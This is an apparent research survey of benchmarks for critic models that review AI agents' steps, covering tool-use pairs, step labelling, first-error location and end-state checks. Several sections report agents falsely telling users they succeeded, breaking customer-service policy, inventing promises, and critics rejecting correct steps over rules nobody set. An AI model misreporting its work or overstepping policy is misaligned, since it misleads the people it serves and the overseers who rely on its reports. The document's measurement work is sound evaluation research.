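The o1-preview model reliably preferred the correction in somewhere between 60% and 80% of the pairs, compared with between 35% and 68% for the average model.

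A pairwise test is easier than reviewing a single step, because one version is always worse and the difference between the two narrows down where the error could be. A pairwise score also doesn't measure false alarms. A critic could rank every pair correctly and still reject every step when reviewing them one at a time.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, use the same format on tasks from four collections: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. They released the benchmark in January 2026 with 984 pairs, which they built in two ways:

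- **Offline.** A model receives a reference solution up to a certain step and proposes the next action. If the tool or the main arguments differ from the reference, the proposal becomes the incorrect action and the reference the correct one.
- **Online.** An agent attempts the whole task. If it fails, a language model that has the reference finds the first incorrect step and writes a correction.

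Either method can produce bad pairs. An action that differs from the reference may be just as good, and the language model may identify the wrong step as the error. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 vote on each pair. They kept pairs that all three approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 verified pairs, people agreed with 96% of them.

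They then tested general-purpose models, process reward models (PRMs) for mathematics and web browsing, and three PRMs that they had trained for tool use. The table shows a selection, with the last column calculated from the published scores:

| Critic | All four collections | BFCL | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.1 | 45.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | 44.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.2 | 40.8 | 84.0 |
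| Qwen3-14B | 63.0 | 35.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.4 | 30.1 | 55.8 |
| Llemma-7b-prm, for mathematics | 52.8 | 45.0 | 55.5 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO, for tool use | 78.6 | 86.4 | 76.0 |

ToolPRM-GRPO had the best average with only 4 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that specialised training matters. But its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On the other three collections, the large general-purpose models beat it by at least 8 points.

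On BFCL, every general-purpose model scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. This includes GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which should have had an advantage because they helped choose the pairs. ToolPRM-GRPO was trained on other BFCL pairs and may have learned something about them that general-purpose models haven't. That could be a quirk in how Li and colleagues made the labels, or a real rule about using the tools. In one example of such a rule, the agent has to change directory before copying files, because the copy command works only in the current directory.

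Its results on GTA and ToolTalk are better evidence of skill, because it wasn't trained on either. It averaged 79.0% on them, up from 64.9% for Qwen3-4B, the model it started from. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for choosing the right action, seems to have been essential, because two versions trained only to imitate example answers fell to 51.6% and 56.0%. The four PRMs for mathematics and web browsing averaged between 49% and 53% across all four collections, so their training didn't carry over to tool use.

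### Labelling every step

AgentProcessBench, released in March 2026, gives the critic a task closer to its real job. Fan and colleagues had five agents attempt 200 tasks each, which produced 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. The critic labels each step +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful.

Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the critic's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the critic's first −1 is on the same step as the annotators'. If neither used a −1, that also counts as a match. These are the results for seven of the 20 critics, all released by early 2026:

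| Critic | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Going by the published shares of correct steps, a critic could score about 63% by labelling every step +1. Eight of the 20 critics did worse than that. On BFCL, where about 77% of the steps are correct, only three critics scored higher than this method would. Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking reached 81.8% on BFCL and 79.7% on GAIA. Labelling every step +1 would score only about 38% on GAIA, so the model beat that baseline by about 42 points there, compared with about 5 points on BFCL.

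Human agreement sets a rough limit on how well a critic can do. The annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, but for each run they could see labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they might have copied them. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of the steps.

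Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier without biasing it much. The drop from 89.1% is also consistent with some copying, but there can't have been much, since the final human labels matched each of the three models on only 67% to 72% of the steps. If careful people working independently achieve 84%, the best critic's 81.6% is quite close.

Critics tend to give +1 to too many steps. Both Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the best open model did this, and the open model did it more. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the critics often marked them +1. Even a careful reader can find it hard to choose a label, because whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent later does with the result.

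However, most of the best critic's mistakes must be on steps that people labelled +1 or −1. Neutral steps make up only about 5% of the dataset, so mislabelling all of them would lower a critic's accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues also read through the critics' mistakes and describe five common types. Three of them involve missing an error:

- A wrong fact or a breach of policy is small or buried in a long text.
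- The agent's reasoning is flawed, for example because it repeats a failed action without changing anything.
- The tool call has a subtle fault, such as the wrong tool or bad syntax.

A critic can also overanalyze a correct step and reject it for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. In the museum example, it might reject a step because the agent didn't confirm the price by phone, although nobody asked for a call. The last type of error is misjudging exploration. A third search for the ticket price could be necessary, harmless or wasteful, and critics have trouble distinguishing these cases.

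Longer runs are harder to review. On the longest quarter of runs in each collection, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22 points, depending on the critic. Reasoning before answering usually made critics more accurate. It raised Qwen3-8B's step accuracy from 57.1% to 63.2%, but GPT-5.2 with thinking did worse than GPT-5.2-Chat on BFCL and τ²-Bench.

### Newer critics on single steps

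Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, tested models from later in 2026 on 60 steps from AgentProcessBench. They chose two tool calls from each of 30 runs, one that began a series of −1 labels and the closest earlier call labeled +1. Each critic judged each call twice, deciding whether it was incorrect or counterproductive, and Xia and colleagues counted an objection only if the critic objected both times.

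They also varied how much of the run the critic saw. One version stopped at the call, before the tool returned anything, while the other continued to the end of the run. The table shows how many of the 30 incorrect and 30 correct calls each critic objected to:

| Critic | Incorrect calls, run stops at the call | Correct calls, run stops at the call | Incorrect calls, full run | Correct calls, full run |
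|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 7 | 16 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 did best, but it still missed at least a quarter of the incorrect calls. Seeing the rest of the run reduced false alarms for the other four critics. It didn't consistently help them find errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 found six fewer. Part of the improvement may be hindsight, because the annotators had also seen the complete runs. A critic that has to approve a payment in advance can't see the rest of the run. The first two columns show this condition, in which most of these models objected to 23% to 30% of correct calls.

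With only 30 calls of each kind, small differences between the critics may be due to chance. The test is also harder in one respect than labelling a whole run, because it includes only the first step of each series of errors and so gives a critic no credit for marking the later steps that depend on it.

Xia and colleagues found a fault in an earlier version of this test. The software that converted the runs to text had left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps appeared blank. Claude Opus 5 mostly declined to judge the blank steps. When the run stopped at the blank step, GPT-5.6 Luna objected to 20 of the 26 incorrect steps and 22 of the 27 correct ones. Someone who looked only at the incorrect steps would have thought Luna was finding most of the errors, even though it couldn't see any of the calls. Developers should therefore check what the critic receives and always include correct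 steps in the test.

### When errors are rare

Half of the calls in that test were incorrect, but errors can be much rarer in practice. For *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of runs in which agents operated computers and phones. Only about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps were wrong, so a critic that accepted every step would be about 90% accurate without finding any errors.

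Wan and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for incorrect steps, which combines precision (the share of the critic's objections that are right) and recall (the share of errors the critic finds).

Their best critic, a July 2026 system that combines DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, had a precision of 48.7%, a recall of 43.0% and an F1 of 45.7%. At those rates, on 5,000 steps with 500 errors, it would find 215 errors, miss 285 and wrongly flag about 226 correct steps. Its accuracy would be just under the 90% that accepting every step would achieve.

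Wan and colleagues chose runs whose outcome wasn't clear from the screenshots, so these runs were unusually hard. But even with a good critic, many objections will be false alarms when errors are rare. With the full run, Claude Opus 5 found 22 of 30 errors and wrongly objected to 2 of 30 correct steps. At those rates, if one step in ten is wrong, only 55% of its objections would be right.

People and critics also agree less about steps than about outcomes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports this pattern in all three settings it examined. It attributes the gap to process judgments being more subjective, though subjectivity couldn't explain the whole gap in OSWorld-Pro.

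### Finding the first error

A developer who wants to fix an agent mainly needs to know where it first went wrong. Scoring only the first error also avoids inflating the scores of weak agents that stop early, because stopping early doesn't change where the first mistake is.

Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps. In AgentProcessBench, 19 of the 20 critics had lower average first-error accuracy than step accuracy. A critic that flags an error two steps late can still label most of the run correctly, but it gets no credit for finding the first error.

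Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, Traverse, tests this on much longer runs. It contains 1,423 runs from software engineering, computer use and science, and the first two kinds average around 30 steps. Annotators counted a step as an error only if:

- the agent was making a decision that changed something, not just reading
- the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time
- it led away from any path that could still solve the task

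Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

The six critics were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B. The best results were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use. Scores depend heavily on the test, since Gemini 3 Flash reached 65.8% in AgentProcessBench. Runs in that benchmark average fewer than nine steps, and critics also earn credit for recognising a run without errors. Traverse scores error location only on failed runs, and critics must identify the exact step.

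Training can improve this skill. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a critic with 4 billion parameters, and it found the first mistake more often than the much larger models. They had to design its reward carefully because most steps are correct. If $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it rejects, an obvious reward is the average, $(R_c + R_i)/2$. But a critic that accepts everything would then earn 0.5. They used the product instead for failed runs:

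$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \cdot R_i$$

This is zero for a critic that accepts every step or rejects every step. A smaller part of the total reward depends on the critic correctly judging whether the run contains a mistake.

A critic's score for finding the first error means little unless we know where first errors usually occur. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI systems doing scientific research, 68.1% of first errors are in the first step, so a critic could score 68.1% by always naming that step. Errors are more spread out in TRAIL, another collection. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the middle step finds the error in 10% of TRAIL's research runs and 3% of its software runs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named the exact step in none of the 143 runs and came within two steps in 18%.

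When several agents work together, critics are better at identifying which agent caused a failure than which step did. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one set of runs but the right step in only 6.9%. A developer who sees only the agent's name could greatly overestimate how well the critic diagnosed the failure.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a test on 30-step runs with planted errors, so the location of each mistake was known. GPT-4.1, from 2025, found the planted error in 58.8% of the runs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 57.2%. Most of their wrong answers named a later step, and the median late answer was eight steps after the error. The critics may have noticed the consequences of the mistake instead of the mistake itself. When they also had to name the agent and the type of error in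 the same reply, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 50.8% and Claude Sonnet 5's to 51.4%.

### Does the first error explain the failure?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested some of the newest critics without treating human labels as the right answer. They collected 47 failed and 10 successful runs by a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. Critics marked the first mistake in each run or answered that there wasn't one:

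| Critic | Failed runs with no mistake marked | Successful runs with a mistake marked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-6 models almost always found something to criticise. Some of these objections may have been fair, because an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. But a human annotator marked a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, under the same conditions as the human, marked none. So strictness can vary greatly between critic models released within months of each other.

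The critics also disagreed about where the mistakes were. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for only 21 of the 57 runs. The human and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed more often, on 15 of the 30 failed runs that both reviewed.

Shen and colleagues then restarted the agent from different points in the failed runs, many times from each, to estimate its chance of success. If $h_t$ is the history after step $t$ and $V(h_t)$ is the chance of success from there, the damage done by a step $m$ is

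$$\Delta_m = V(h_{m-1}) - V(h_m)$$

In a test of 95 steps that critics had marked as the first mistake, the estimated chance of success didn't fall at all for 64, and it fell by 0.2 or more for only four. Of 188 answers about failed runs, just seven identified the step where the chance of success fell most.

This is strong evidence that a critic's "first mistake" often isn't the turning point of the run, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. If the agent makes the same mistake almost every time it reaches that point, its chance of success is already low, so the mistake causes little further drop. A mistake can also come after the run is already lost. Small drops are also hard to detect, because many estimates rested on just 16 restarts. Human labels had the same problem. When Shen and colleagues tested ten steps labeled by the human annotator, the chance of success didn't fall at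 five of them.

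## What step review finds that outcome scoring misses, and the reverse

The quality of an agent's steps often doesn't match the result of its run. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were wrong, and in failed runs between 25.5% and 64.3% were right, according to the human labels that Fan and colleagues collected for AgentProcessBench. The number of wrong steps per run in this table is calculated from the average length of a successful run:

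| Tasks | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps per successful run | Right steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 0.4 | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 0.5 | 27.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 1.0 | 47.3% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 0.4 | 64.3% |

HotpotQA has the largest share of wrong steps, but its successful runs average fewer than three steps. Successful runs on τ²-Bench are much longer and contain about one wrong step each, counting errors caused by earlier ones. In failed τ²-Bench runs, 47.3% of the steps were right and 48.0% were wrong, so discarding those runs loses about as many right steps as wrong ones.

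People found these mistakes, but a critic model might miss them. Planting faults deliberately is a good way to test a critic, because their locations are then known.

### Planting faults in correct runs

Mohammadi did this on the simulated refund desk whose rule engine traces input values. A script that always follows the shop's procedure produced 100 correct runs. A second program took correct runs and planted one fault in each. It edited the tool calls at a single step and then ran them again, so the observations were what the tools would really have returned. There were 50 faults of each type, which made 400 runs in total:

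| Fault | What the agent does | Kind of fault | Final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | Silent | Unchanged |
| Invented input | Looks up the policy for an item code that doesn't exist | Silent | Unchanged |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Silent, or loud if the shop charges a restocking fee | Unchanged |
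| Ignored result | Refunds the full price although the check authorized less | Loud | Unchanged |
| Early stop | Says it is looking into the request, then stops | Loud | Changed |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Silent | Changed |

A fault is silent if the run still reaches the required end state, and loud if it doesn't. Silent faults are possible here because the refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real payment system might. Of the 300 faults, a program that compared only the end state, as τ-bench's does, would catch the 125 loud ones and miss the 175 silent ones.

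The two main critics ran on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and judged whether the reply resolved the request. The other read every thought, tool call and observation, and checked each step against the shop's procedure.

### Paired discrimination

If a critic flags half of the runs with a certain fault, that sounds useful. But it isn't if the critic also flags half of the same runs without the fault. Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from. Paired discrimination is the difference between two shares:

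$$\Delta = \text{share flagged with the fault} - \text{share flagged without it}$$

A critic scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 if it flags faulty and correct runs at the same rate, no matter how many faulty runs it flags.

For example, the reply-only critic flagged 25 of the 50 runs with an invented promise. It also flagged 17 of the 50 original runs, which didn't contain the promise:

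$$\Delta = \frac{25}{50} - \frac{17}{50} = +0.16$$

For the wrong-tool faults, it flagged 17 of the 50 runs with the fault and the same 17 when the fault was absent, so its paired discrimination was zero.

On the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, this critic's recall ranged from 34% to 76%. Its paired discrimination was necessarily zero on all four, because it received the same text with and without the fault. Someone who looked only at recall could wrongly conclude that the critic caught about three quarters of the wrong-amount refunds.

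Recall differed between fault types because of the requests in which the faults were planted, rather than the faults themselves. The critic flagged 23 of the 34 correct runs that ended in a refund, but 10 of the 66 that ended with the agent handing the case to a person. Mohammadi could plant skipped checks and wrong amounts only in runs with a refund, so these faults had the highest recall. When he repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, and the critic again failed to distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

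Reporting silent and loud faults separately doesn't solve this problem. The reply-only critic flagged 84% of the loud faults and 45% of the silent ones, which makes it look good at catching faults that affect the end state. But its paired discrimination was only +0.39 on loud faults and +0.05 on silent ones, all of it from the two fault types that change the reply.

The step-by-step critic flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. On the five types of fault that involve a step the agent took, it named the right step whenever it caught the fault. That is far better than the 32.3% the best general-purpose critic scored on Traverse, but the correct runs here have only six steps and each faulty run has a single planted error.

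This result is impressive for such a small model, but there are three reasons for caution:

- With only 100 correct runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. If one run in twenty were faulty, only 55% of the critic's objections would then be right.
- The prompt told the critic what to look for. It lists the six types of fault, and its example of a wrong tool is looking up the order a second time instead of the refund policy, which is exactly the fault that Mohammadi planted. The reply-only critic got the same list.
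- In 75 of the 200 runs, the reply still gave the authorized amount although the agent had refunded more. A critic that reads the steps could notice the mismatch, and a real agent would be unlikely to leave this clue.

### What the critic sees and what it is asked

The two critics differed both in what they read and in what Mohammadi asked them to do. To separate the two, he tested all four combinations on the same model, this time with 141 correct runs so that every fault had its original:

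| Critic reads | Critic's task | Correct runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

Asking a critic to check steps it couldn't see had almost no effect. When the critic could see the steps, its paired discrimination on the unchanged replies rose from zero to +0.69, even though it had to judge only the reply. The false alarms also disappeared, probably because the steps showed that an ordinary refund was justified.

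The instruction to check each step accounted for the rest of the improvement, from +0.69 to +1.00. Without it, the critic still flagged all 100 refunds that the agent had made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented item codes and 6 of the 50 wrong-tool calls. These faults didn't affect the refund, so ignoring them was defensible given the critic's instructions. A developer who wants the critic to report harmless mistakes has to include that explicitly in the instructions.

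### What the step critic missed

The step critic missed 43 of the 300 faults, and 41 of these were invented promises. Mohammadi had used four false sentences for this type of fault. The critic flagged the one about a 10-euro voucher all eight times, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs in total.

In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, though none of the observations mentioned this. The critic went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the critic mentioned the false sentence in the reply and accepted it. Under the procedure in its prompt, a reply may contain only claims that the observations support, so the critic had both the rule and the evidence. A separate check of the reply might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test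 one.

A smaller critic, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of about −0.01. Its F1 score was still 0.85, because three quarters of the runs were faulty and flagging every run would score about the same. It named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its reviews contained some information about the faults even though its verdicts did not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones.

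Having the larger model review each run three times and take a majority vote didn't help either. It caught 253 faults instead of 257 and took three times as long. The vote missed 42 invented promises. In 32 of those cases, all three reviews had missed the promise, and voting can only correct mistakes that vary from one review to the next.

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests as the agent. The rule engine and a check of the end state flagged 13 of these runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. Versions of the two main critics then reviewed the same 60 runs:

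| Critic | Flagged, of the 13 faulty runs | Flagged, of the 47 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply and judges it | 11 | 18 |
| Reads and checks every step | 6 | 4 |

The step critic raised far fewer false alarms than the reply-only critic, but it missed more than half of the faulty runs. In all seven runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved. The steps the agent took were fine, but it left out a necessary one. The reply-only critic did well on these runs because the faults show in the reply.

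The rule engine can't detect every type of fault, so some of the 47 runs that passed may also be faulty. The four runs the step critic flagged each contained a repeated call. The same model served as agent and critic, which may have made the critic less likely to flag faults the model tends to make.

These results come from one simulated shop, two small models and planted faults, each made with a single edit. The real agent's faults were much less varied than the planted ones. Apart from the zero on unchanged replies, the figures may be very different for a stronger critic or a more complicated task.

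### Successes that break the procedure

To see how often agents succeed by breaking the rules, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed runs by three agents on τ-bench. They counted a success as compliant only if it met six requirements:

- The agent's actions followed the shop's policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It had done what it claimed to have done.
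- It reported data from the tools accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

GPT-5 acted as the critic, with access to the policy, the reference information for the task and the complete run. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Agent and task | Success rate | Successful and compliant | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
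| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Counting violations also changes the ranking of the models. Mistral-Large-3 completed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but far fewer without a violation. Consistency scores drop even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation in any of them.

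Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the critic had rejected and agreed with it on about 95%. They didn't do the same for the runs it accepted, so it may have missed other violations. GPT-5 also reviewed its own runs, so its low violation rate could partly reflect lenient reviewing.

Many of the violations were in the agent's messages to the customer, not in its tool calls. In the airline runs, false statements about policy or data made up 35% of the violations by GPT-5, 65% of those by Kimi-K2-Thinking and 55% of those by Mistral-Large-3. A critic that reviews only tool calls would miss these statements, and the invented promises at the refund desk suggest that even a critic that reads the messages may accept them. The test also treats all violations as equally serious, so misquoting a rule disqualifies a run, as does paying out money that the policy forbids.

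The problem is even more common in *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of regulated customer service. It tested seven models on 120 tasks in areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one example, two agents file the same dispute about a bank payment, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. US rules require that notice in this case, but the database record is identical with or without it.

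Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right end state, but in 466 of those (80%) the agent broke at least one procedural requirement. The best model, GLM-5.1, passed both checks on 21.7% of tasks. In banking, 94.3% of runs ended in the right state, but only 5.7% also followed the procedure.

A program checked the order of events and the use of tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether the agent had made a misleading promise. Of the 466 runs, 329 failed only because of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict, so the result depends heavily on its accuracy. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the model on 88.3% of them. The published precision and recall imply that the expert marked 93 of these runs as failures and the model marked 87. The model was therefore slightly too lenient on this sample, and its errors don't explain the high rate of violations. But Yu and colleagues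 had used the same 120 runs to refine the model's instructions, so it may be less accurate on others.

The rate is much lower in programming. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which a coding agent's fix for a real software problem passed the tests. They classified 10.7% as lucky passes, which include fixes the agent reached by blind trial and error or never tested. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

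*AgentLens* scores each run with a program rather than a language-model critic. The program compares the run with a map of other successful solutions to the same problem and checks whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. This makes the score repeatable, but it can penalize originality. The researchers classified 15 of the 122 lucky passes as valid solutions that took a different approach, and another 41 as partial fixes that passed because the tests were too weak. Better tests would have caught these 41 without any review of the steps.

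The rates of 10.7%, 27% to 78% and 80% aren't directly comparable. Each depends on how many requirements the researchers checked and how strictly, and an agent has more opportunities to break a rule in a regulated bank than in a code repository. At any of these rates, training a new agent on all successful runs will also teach it some bad habits.

### False claims of success

An agent can also fail and tell the user that it has succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such claims in 9,876 τ²-Bench runs by eight model families. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 48% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the phone, which may discourage false claims, but this is hard to confirm from only one such setting.

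On AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, agents that failed a task and reported a result claimed success 75.8% of the time. These agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o. On τ²-Bench, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often used its reasoning to explain why an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

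An end-state check catches all of these failures, but critics that read the run mostly didn't. Advani tested how well five models could tell false claims from real successes, using AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when it didn't see the agent's closing message. Critics told to go through the run turn by turn scored between 0.46 and 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 when it was shown the full task specification, which the agent hadn't seen.

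The critics generally rated runs in which the agent admitted failure below runs in which it falsely claimed success, seemingly because they favoured confident language. A simple classifier based on word patterns did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Reviewers who could check only a tenth of the runs would find 72% of the false claims using the classifier, compared with 13% using the best critic. But Advani had trained the classifier on labelled runs from the same domains. Training it on airline runs and testing it on retail runs, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC to about 0.7.

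These results seem to contradict Mohammadi's, where the step critic caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. One explanation is that the critics had different tasks. Advani's critics went through the turns but had to judge whether the agent had completed the task, while Mohammadi's compared each step with a short written procedure. The refund desk is also much simpler than τ²-Bench, and its critic was given a list of likely faults. Advani's critics all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

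Specific criteria seem to help the critic. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* reports that its critic could generally identify false claims from the tool calls. In one run, the agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, and the critic detected that the call contained no attachment. A missing attachment is much easier to spot than a change to the wrong one of two similar bookings, where the call looks normal and returns a confirmation.

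### Critics that inspect the end state

An end-state check shows what the agent's actions did, which isn't always clear from the record. An agent may edit a document without saving it, or an operation may fail without an error message. The agent may also complete the task but change something else along the way. In *Fara-1.5 (2026)*, a language model therefore compares the database before and after the run and checks that the agent made the intended change and no others.

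Writing a separate checking program for every task takes a lot of work, so some researchers let the critic inspect the environment itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested such critics on 516 runs. The tasks involved web research, files and databases, and office documents. For files, databases and documents, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the state at the end of the run. The critic could then open files, query the database or look at the screen before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. The scores are F1 as percentages:

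| Critic | Reads the record only | Can also use tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Access to the environment improved both critics, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, by about 13 points. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 then beat the best critics that just read the record, although Shi and colleagues say that critics with access do so consistently. GPT-5-mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without tools, so a stronger model can partly make up for the lack of access.

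Access raised scores on presentations by 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but on databases by only 2 and 6 points. A database command usually shows what it will change, while a record of mouse clicks shows little about how a slide looks afterwards, so access probably revealed less new information in the database tasks.

The scores are also less impressive than they look. The file and database runs are roughly half successes and half failures. A critic that accepted every run would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1:

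$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Without access, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.3 on files and 66.3 on databases, no better than accepting everything. With access, it scored about 73 on both. More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at its lowest reasoning setting, 76.0 at the middle one and 73.8 at the highest.

The main advantage of inspecting the environment may be that the critic accepts fewer failed runs. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic that reads the recorded run with one that can also examine the phone or computer after the agent has finished. The second critic can't confirm a requirement just because the agent claims to have met it. Examining the device halved the share of failed runs that the critic accepted, from 15.4% to 7.7% on a set of phone tasks and from 27.9% to 13.9% on a set of desktop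 tasks.

Some of this reduction came about because the second critic declined to give a verdict on 18% of the phone runs and 22% of the desktop runs, which Sun and colleagues counted as rejections. On the desktop tasks, it accepted 71.3% of the successful runs, compared with 75.0% for the first critic. That is a good trade if the accepted runs will train another agent, because a false success harms training more than a missing example does.

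*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments (2026)* recommends running the critic in the same environment as the agent, because converting files to text removes details such as spreadsheet formulas. It also warns that a critic with unrestricted access could change the work it is grading. Giving the critic read-only access or a copy of the environment would prevent this.

### When the end-state check is wrong

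End-state checks can also pass an agent that hasn't done the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks (2025)* describes an agent that does nothing and still passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In one airline task, the agent should look up a booking and refuse a refund because the ticket is non-refundable. The correct end state is an unchanged database, which is also the result if the agent ignores the customer. A critic that reads the run could detect that the agent never looked up the booking.

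Outcome checks can also fail good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents (2026)* found that 4.7% of the failures it examined were due to broken tasks, such as those relying on search engines that no longer worked, and warns that checking programs can reject valid solutions their developers didn't anticipate. If the critic finds no bad step in a failed run, the run is worth rechecking because the test may be at fault.

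## Choosing among finished runs: step scores against outcome scores

An agent's choices are partly random, so it may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Developers can therefore have the agent attempt the task several times and use a critic or reward model to choose the best run. They can also compare step scores with outcome scores by ranking the same runs with each, and the more useful score is the one that more often puts a successful run first.

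### Best-of-N selection

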